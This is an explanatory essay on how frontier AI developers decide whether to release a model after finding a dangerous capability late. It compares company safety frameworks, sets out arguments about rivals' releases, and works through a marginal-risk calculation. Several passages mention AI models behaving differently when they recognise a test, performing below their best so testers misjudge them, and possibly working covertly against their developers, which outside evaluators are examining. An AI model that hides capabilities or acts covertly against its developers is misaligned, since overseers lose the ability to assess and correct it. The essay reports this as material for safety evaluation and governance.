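# Releasing frontier AI models after a dangerous capability is found, under pressure from rivals and contracts

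## How a frontier AI company decides to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta train these models and sell access to them. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems. Sometimes a test finds such an ability only days before launch, when rivals already sell comparable models and the company has signed customers and paid for computing capacity. People inside and outside the companies disagree about what the company should do then, and much of the disagreement is about how models are normally released and who makes the final decision.

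Most large developers have published their release procedure as a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they must do if they find any. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The frameworks started as voluntary promises. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

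### From training to launch

Testing usually begins during training and continues until launch, often beyond it. Staff and outside specialists give the model tasks that stand in for the feared harm. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

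The testers then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set down in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each field, High and Critical. In biology, a model is at High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the spread of capable chatbots does not make it easier for a new model to stay below High. A model is at Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right equipment attached, it can carry out the whole process of making one without a human. For cyberattack, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find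 unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path without safeguards. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under Meta's framework as of December 2025, the company stops development if a model reaches the critical level and mitigation fails.

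Deciding whether a test result meets a threshold takes judgement and can take weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. OpenAI reached a firm finding about three weeks after that first conclusion.

The company then chooses safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists those it maintains for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons. Automatic filters screen for dangerous use, and trusted users can get exemptions. Testers, some of them working for bounties, look for ways around the filters. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. OpenAI requires protection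 at different stages for its two levels. At High, the company must have safeguards in place before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards can also use computing power. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

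Reviewers inside the company then assess how much danger remains. They usually measure absolute risk, the chance of severe harm from the company's own model with its safeguards in place, regardless of what other companies do. At OpenAI, the reviewers work from one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a stricter approach called a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and concedes that safety cases are hard to apply to AI models because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

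If the reviewers and decision-makers are satisfied, the company launches the model and publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies it. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that covers its models together and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. A launch alone does not require a new Risk Report, but Anthropic should publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

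OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model but customers cannot. This stage can begin well before the public hears of the model.

### Who signs, and who can only advise

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. The Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, also reviews major contracts for consistency with it. This review could matter a good deal under commercial pressure, since the time to object to a promised delivery date is before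 anyone signs the contract. The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the Officer disagree.

Anthropic's Board of Directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the Board, learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. It is not obvious from the text how this approval would work for a launch between two Risk Reports.

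Other Anthropic employees can raise concerns about a release but don't vote on it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Officer. If the company substantiates the report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the Board promptly. The Trust can also order a review by outside experts, who have 30 days to comment. That is reasonable for a periodic report but too slow for a decision due next week.

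OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and, in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, makes recommendations on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The company's leadership can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. So the nearest counterpart to Anthropic's Officer is a group that leadership can overrule, at least on paper. (An Anthropic chief executive who wanted to overrule the Officer would presumably have ways to try.)

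The OpenAI rules described here are changing. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, parts of which date from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. By November OpenAI was describing the advisory group's role more loosely, saying that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Who does the underlying work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

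In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unfinished models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the role as independent evaluation with published findings. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model, though a damning report could make a launch embarrassing.

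### Why a dangerous capability can surface late

Negligence can cause a surprise nine days before launch, but even with all this testing, a careful company can be surprised in at least three ways.

Developers do not choose a model's abilities one by one. They train it on large amounts of material and reward it for good work, and the skills that make it a better programmer can also make it better at finding flaws in other people's programs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limit of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Testing more often would help, but Anthropic's teams found that a three-month interval between full assessments pushed them to test often rather than thoroughly. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months' worth of later improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing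 power with gains in efficiency. In the same revision it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method, reasoning that the science was too immature to determine how wide the buffer should be.

Testers can also fail to draw out an ability that a model already has. A model that cannot break into a system in an hour with basic tools may manage it in a day with better ones, and an attacker can take that long. Specialists call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation", and only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey included an intention to elicit full capabilities. Fixed tests also cover only the risks somebody thought of beforehand, a limit that OpenAI acknowledged in a December 2026 article, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

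Tests can also miss capabilities because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and that some capabilities might stay undiscovered until after deployment, Eastern Eye reported. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning proves little about how often this happens. Anthropic is more measured in the August report, where it argues that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely in its models but allows that they might be stronger than it believes.

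The distortion also doesn't always make the model look better than it is. RBC-Ukraine reports an OpenAI finding that models more prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test as well as the task) heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. That is mildly reassuring about conduct, but less so about capability, where the worry is that a model performs below its best and the testers take the low score at face value.

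### A case nine days before launch

An invented company is nine days from launching a new model when its testers find that the model can break into well-protected computer systems with hardly any human direction. A rival already sells a comparable model, and three large customers have signed contracts for the new one. The company has also paid for the computing capacity to run it under a compute commitment, a long-term contract that obliges it to pay for such capacity. These commitments can be very large. Eastern Eye, citing Reuters, puts Anthropic's future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at about $518 billion.

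The same finding would trigger different rules at different companies. It appears to reach OpenAI's Critical level, so OpenAI would have to strengthen its protections immediately, whether or not it released the model. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (systems that might pursue aims their developers never intended) and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic's decision would therefore depend more on the judgement of the chief executive and the Officer. This may have changed since, as Eastern Eye mentions an August update and describes the framework as covering cyberattacks.

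The rival's product also makes marginal risk relevant, meaning the risk that a release adds to what other available models already cause. If the rival's model can break into the same systems and has weaker safeguards, the new launch may add little risk. But calling the two models "comparable" doesn't establish this, because models that write equally good software can differ widely in what they can do to a defended network. Nine days is also a short time to test another company's product. Some frameworks consider marginal risk in release decisions, including OpenAI's, which Fortune (2025) reported would let the company consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

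The company has five options.

- It can launch on the day, as planned. If it does so for commercial reasons although a safety finding, a rule or a responsible person called for a hold, the launch is an override. If those responsible examined the finding and honestly judged the existing safeguards sufficient, it is not, and an outsider may struggle to tell the difference.

- A restricted release limits the model to vetted users, or blocks the dangerous functions for most users. Some revenue arrives on time. The company then has nine days to satisfy itself that the vetting and the blocks work, and the three customers may not get everything they signed for.

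- It can delay. A delay counts as a hold when it lasts until the company meets a safety condition, for example that expert attackers fail to get past the new filters. With no condition attached, nobody can say when it should end, and the pressure to end it grows with each week of idle capacity.

- Cancelling gives up the model as a product for good. The weights still exist unless the company deletes them, so the danger of theft remains, and so does the bill for computing.

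- The company can keep the model internal, where its engineers could use it to write code or find flaws in the company's own systems. This keeps it from outside users but does not make it harmless. At OpenAI, staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's messages, its code and its infrastructure, and ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* relays the company's own view that risk rises at that stage. A model that can break into well-protected systems would then be running inside one.

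## The case for holding a release whatever rivals do

The simplest answer to the nine-day case is that the company should hold the release until its safeguards are adequate for what the model can do, whether or not a rival has a comparable product. Anthropic (2023) took this position in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. Better defences against an attack could therefore lower the safeguards a model needed, but the arrival of a dangerous rival model could not. Anthropic said it did this to avoid a "race to the bottom".

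### Why wait when a rival has not

The most direct argument for holding a release is that a company is responsible for what it chooses to sell. If an attacker uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the company contributed to that, even if the attacker could have bought the same help elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, responds to the promise to be no worse than one's rivals by writing that "reality does not grade on a curve". This argument is better at establishing who is to blame than how many people get hurt, so someone who cares only about outcomes will still want to know whether waiting prevents any harm.

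A promise is also more valuable if it still binds when it is hard to keep. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people need to rely on commitments most when circumstances are unfavourable. Such a promise also changes what a company does long before it finds a dangerous capability. In 2023 Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before release, and to checking its contracts with distribution partners against the policy. A company that expects to wait if necessary has a reason not to guarantee a delivery date. If it expects to make an exception instead, it will probably sign the guarantee, and the contract will make the exception look unavoidable once a dangerous capability is found.

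Some evidence for this effect comes from Holden Karnofsky, an opponent of fixed promises who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he defends the rewrite but credits the old version with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from busy people in many departments, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from the public goal and less from the threat of a pause. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, since Anthropic had both at once.

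Exceptions may also spread from one company to another. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's retreat to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to encourage those that never wanted to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts assessed nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that any of them copied another, because all four face the same market.

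Lawmakers watch these promises too. Karnofsky observes that regulation can much more easily require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, arguing that if this is true, a company that stops making firm commitments leaves legislators with less to write into law.

The last argument concerns the judgement of people who decide under a deadline. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic faced such decisions, staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think his colleagues made unreasonable calls. A supporter of fixed rules will still conclude that people under this pressure should not also be free to decide at the time whether the rule applies.

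Karnofsky draws the opposite conclusion, blaming the pressure on the automatic penalty and expecting more honest risk assessments without it. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's own justifications for rewriting its rules was that the old ones gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached. Karnofsky is probably right that a fixed rule moves the pressure from the release decision to the test result. But without the rule, the launch date and the contracts would still discourage a company from declaring a threshold reached. It might be better to keep the rule and have someone with no stake in the launch judge the test.

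### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's early policies contained the strongest promise of this kind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to proposals from the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reached level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks.

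Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a warning came and the protections against theft of the model were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. What happened next depended on the finding:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put the protections in place.
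- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be stronger than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

A level 3 model could go on sale only after leading specialists had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it with its safeguards on. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject, and the subjects had to include cybersecurity.

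The board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided the company published the change before applying it. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. A competitor with a good product and a head start would have fallen far short of such an emergency.

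In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise and tightened it in one respect. The company now had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else treat the threshold as reached. It also made waiting more flexible by letting the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures while the full safeguards were unfinished. These measures had to give the same level of assurance, and could include blocking certain answers or handing requests in a dangerous field to a weaker model. If they fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model until the full standard was in place, though it expected to need this rarely.

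Two other changes weakened the promise. Anthropic no longer set a separate threshold for cyberattack, instead listing it as a capability to keep assessing and allowing itself to do the testing after release. It also added a footnote allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out this kind of excuse in a footnote. It kept its main promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and repeated it in March 2025.

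The promise seems never to have forced a pause. Mowshowitz mentions a prediction market on whether it would, which stood near zero by April 2026. The promise did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. That same month it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its list of policy changes. Mowshowitz complains more generally that the company changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and the timing of this change gives his complaint some support.

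### The charge of a broken promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with published risk reports, a list of safety goals and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on, and of making future cooperation harder among AI companies and between them and governments. Much of the evidence concerns what employees said in private. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another participant, aysja, says that people made career decisions based on it.

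Karnofsky replies there that such claims probably contain some truth, but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. He now says he was describing the conditions as they were, which did not rule out the company changing them later. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Anthropic and its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

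The policy's text alone gives Anthropic a fair defence, since the board could always amend the policy and the 2024 footnote gave notice of an exception for rivals. But a company can't ask outsiders to trust a commitment and then point out that it could cancel it at any time. Habryka complains that if the promise depended on other companies making the same one, Anthropic could have written that down.

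Only some of the critics want the old rule back. Habryka considers it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company to lose trust over it. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He adds that essentially nobody wants the company to pause senselessly just to keep a commitment. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, tells Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers describe the industry's retreat as a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though they gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of the nine companies.

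Mowshowitz relays a worry from Chris Painter of METR that, without a fixed threshold, danger can rise a little with each model and no single release looks like the one to stop. A fixed threshold gives everyone a point at which to become alarmed.

### Were the promises too rigid?

Karnofsky's case deserves attention partly because he helped invent these policies, working with METR in 2023. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks specific commitments about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, and that a company that guesses wrong is stuck with work that makes nobody safer. Its staff then start to follow only the letter of rules they think unreasonable, and people come to resent safety policies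 in general.

Karnofsky's main example is theft of model weights. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached certain thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He quotes the research institute RAND, which found the highest level of security "currently not possible". The goal was so far off that it stopped motivating staff, who could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

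This is a serious problem for a promise to stop *training*, but less so for a promise to hold a release. The safeguards that a release most often depends on are filters, monitoring and vetting of users, and Karnofsky himself says a demanding public goal produced results there. If a necessary safeguard isn't achievable, supporters of holding will say the developer should delay the release until it is. Karnofsky disagrees because he expects other developers to carry on. The dispute is then about whether one company's waiting does any good, which better-drafted thresholds would not settle.

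Some thresholds were premature. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded its test for self-copying models to a checkpoint because it decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not call for level 3 safeguards. If a model had reached that level a year earlier, the company might have stopped work over something it later judged tolerable. But Anthropic corrected this mistake through the ordinary amendment process and kept the promise to wait. Aysja similarly argues that readers expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the link between a dangerous capability and a pause. Karnofsky answers that people should expect any new kind of risk policy to change dramatically.

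Tests that can't rule a capability out are a harder problem. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company was still in a "grey zone", without compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company that holds every model it can't clear might hold harmless ones for years, and if it tries to raise the alarm in the meantime, he expects others to accuse it of crying wolf. Anthropic has had similar difficulty testing for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but admitted that such findings were becoming more subjective than it would like.

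The biological case also suggests how a company can act despite the uncertainty. Anthropic assumed the worst about the capability and added safeguards, so it could release its models before the science was settled. Doubt about a capability leads to a long hold only when adequate safeguards don't exist or take a long time to build. That will sometimes happen, and a company that holds back a harmless model will then lose something by being cautious.

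Delay also withholds benefits. Anthropic noted in 2023 that more dangerous models would probably have more powerful good uses too, perhaps including preventing catastrophes. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair them, and releasing it later does not undo an attack that happened during the delay. But if a rival sells a comparable model, the delay harms the public less, because the hospital can buy that one. If the rival's model is similar enough that a second release adds little danger, the second release probably adds little benefit too, and the delay mostly costs the company revenue. The exception would be a company with better safeguards than its rival, since each customer it won would be using a safer product.

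Karnofsky thinks stopping alone could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doubts that he could define them well enough for a public commitment. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz finds little reassurance in goals that a company can drop when they start to hurt it. He argues that public anger at a broken promise was supposed to enforce the promise, so that anger is a poor reason to promise less. He has also said that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period despite serious harm to itself.

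### What the company should do with nine days left

The company should announce a hold now, with a written condition for ending it that depends only on its own model and safeguards. Nine days might be enough for dozens of hours of expert testing, but probably not for fixing what the experts find and testing again, so the company should tell its three customers early that the date is likely to slip. They can keep using the older model, as Anthropic planned for its partners in 2023, and the company can use some of the computing capacity to run it.

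The company needs to secure the weights and restrict its own staff's use of the model, since internal use was a form of deployment under Anthropic's 2023 rules. It does not need to test the rival's product. It can release a version with the dangerous functions blocked if it can show that the blocks give the same assurance as the full safeguards, but the launch date is not evidence that they do. If the threshold seems badly drawn, the company can amend it after the hold, when no launch depends on the decision.

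## The case for letting rivals' releases change the decision

If a company holds back a model without considering what rivals have released, the delay can hurt the company badly and protect nobody. If a rival's product can already break into the same networks and has weaker filters, attackers will go on using it while the company waits. Several large developers allow for this in their safety frameworks, though they differ a lot on what a company has to show before a rival's release can change its decision.

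### Why the weakest protections set the pace

Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which no developer can achieve alone the result that all of them might prefer. The public bears the combined risk from every developer's models, so it is still exposed if one developer stops to build safeguards while others keep selling poorly protected systems. Meanwhile, the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concluded that the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

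Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an unnamed executive made the same point to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The worry predates the rewrite, since a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier piece on such commitments, which warned that even regulation might be too hard to enforce universally.

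One claim is that a release adds little danger when a comparable model is already on sale. Another is that holding back makes things worse because less careful companies gain ground. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second. The first concerns how much danger a single release adds, while the second is a prediction about how competitors behave, which formal models of racing try to capture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the second when he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

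Neither claim requires believing that the dangerous release is safe. Anthropic publishes one list of what it will do on its own and a more demanding list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wants outside bodies, ideally backed by national law, to decide which developers must meet the second list and whether they have. Its position is similar to that of a factory owner who campaigns for a pollution limit but keeps the factory running until the limit passes. Mowshowitz points out the uncomfortable implication that if the second list describes what safety takes, a company doing less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

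By the same argument, a company must also sometimes wait. If nobody else has a comparable model, all the danger from a release is new. If every rival has good safeguards, attackers will choose the model released with poor ones. Anthropic still promises to delay in these two situations.

### Anthropic's Appendix A

The promises are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has three scenarios:

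- Anthropic is in the lead. It has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and delay until it does.
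- A competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces one of its priority risks significantly more than its own measures do, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to catch up, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

This list leaves out the case that motivated the rewrite, in which a competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. The second scenario depends on evidence about all competitors, so a single careless one is enough to end the duty there. Uncertainty also weakens the duty to delay, because in both scenarios it begins only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and it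 will then use its best judgement.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. It covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. A doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI systems had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. Under Anthropic's rules, the finding in the nine-day case would not by itself make Appendix A apply.

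Anthropic may already be within the appendix's scope. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The first scenario covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so expectations about future models can be enough to bring it within scope. But Anthropic did not tell investors which models it meant or when it expected them.

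The first scenario requires a lead as well as an imminent, highly capable model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing on November 30 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If "soon" includes a few months, Anthropic could cross its most serious threshold without having to delay under that scenario.

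Yet in the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company that reserves the right to consider its rivals can still hold back while they are close behind. The episode supports Anthropic's claim that the appendix is a minimum. It is weaker evidence about the rule, because Amodei presented the delay as a choice, and the next chief executive could choose differently.

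### What Anthropic owes when it points to a rival

A separate part of the policy covers a case that Appendix A leaves out, in which Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others already cause. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its current and future models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and push for regulation.

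A decision that relies "partly" on rivals' releases requires this analysis, but the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so an Officer who thought the comparison useful but not decisive could in good faith keep the decision from the Board.

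The Trust's consent may also be a weaker check than it looks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Board and Trust approval is still worth having because it makes more people put their names to a decision, including some who don't run the business day to day.

Anthropic has two other duties, regardless of how much weight it gives to rivals. It must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others cause. And if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must share the full version with external reviewers. It may split the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one receives each part. The Trust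 approves the reviewers, and neither a reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved can have a financial interest in Anthropic.

### OpenAI's clause, and what other companies wrote

OpenAI's rule is shorter and, in some ways, stricter. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability in that field and does not protect it as OpenAI would. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information showing that they are.

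The clause doesn't let OpenAI drop safeguards altogether, and a rumour that a rival is about to launch isn't enough to invoke it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so the clause could change. If the new version still let OpenAI relax its safeguards but no longer required them to be stronger than the rival's, the rule would be much weaker.

Anthropic has no general duty to be safer than a careless competitor, but in some fields it has a better commitment, a minimum that doesn't depend on competitors. It promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now. Its table of thresholds contains no equivalent promise for a model that is good at breaking into computers, so a rule like OpenAI's would add more there.

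Google DeepMind's version is the least specific about procedure. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit to staying ahead of other developers on safeguards.

Meta builds the comparison with rivals into its threshold. Read literally, its "uniquely enable" test means that a model may never reach the threshold if it can do only what a rival's product already does. This version is easy to miss because Meta doesn't need to make or announce an exception.

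xAI's framework of August 2025 took nearly the opposite approach. It set pass marks for the company's own model, such as answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A rival's launch doesn't move a score like that. But a fixed pass mark is only as demanding as the test behind it, so xAI's rule is not necessarily safer than OpenAI's.

### How much danger does a second model add?

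OpenAI's second condition, that the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk, depends on a calculation that people often leave vague. Suppose the rival's model carries a 2% yearly risk of a severe event and the company's own model carries 1.5%. (Nobody can measure these risks so precisely. The figures only show how the reasoning works.)

Let *p* be the chance that the company's model would lead to a severe event in a given year if it were the only one available, here 1.5%. Let *q* be the chance that, in a year when this would happen, the rival's model would lead to a severe event too. The company's release then adds

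*p* × (1 − *q*)

to the chance of at least one severe event. Everything depends on *q*:

| How the two risks relate | *q* | Added by the company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers simply use the worse-protected model | 100% | 0 points | 2% |
| The risks mostly overlap | 80% | 0.3 points | 2.3% |
| The risks are independent | 2% | 1.47 points | 3.47% |

The last total comes from multiplying the chances that nothing goes wrong: 1 − (0.98 × 0.985) = 0.0347.

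Deliberate misuse may come close to the top row. A gang that wants to shut down a hospital's network needs only one model that will help, and it will try the one with the weakest filters first. A second model with better filters adds nothing to what the gang can already do. This is the strongest argument for the company that wants to launch, and it is probably about right for much ordinary crime.

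But attackers don't always get their first choice. The rival may close their accounts, or its model may be worse at the part of the attack they find hard. A request that one company's filter blocks may pass the other's. Attackers can also divide the work between two models, so that neither company can see the whole plan. Any of these moves the case towards the middle row. An addition of 0.3 points raises the total risk by 15%.

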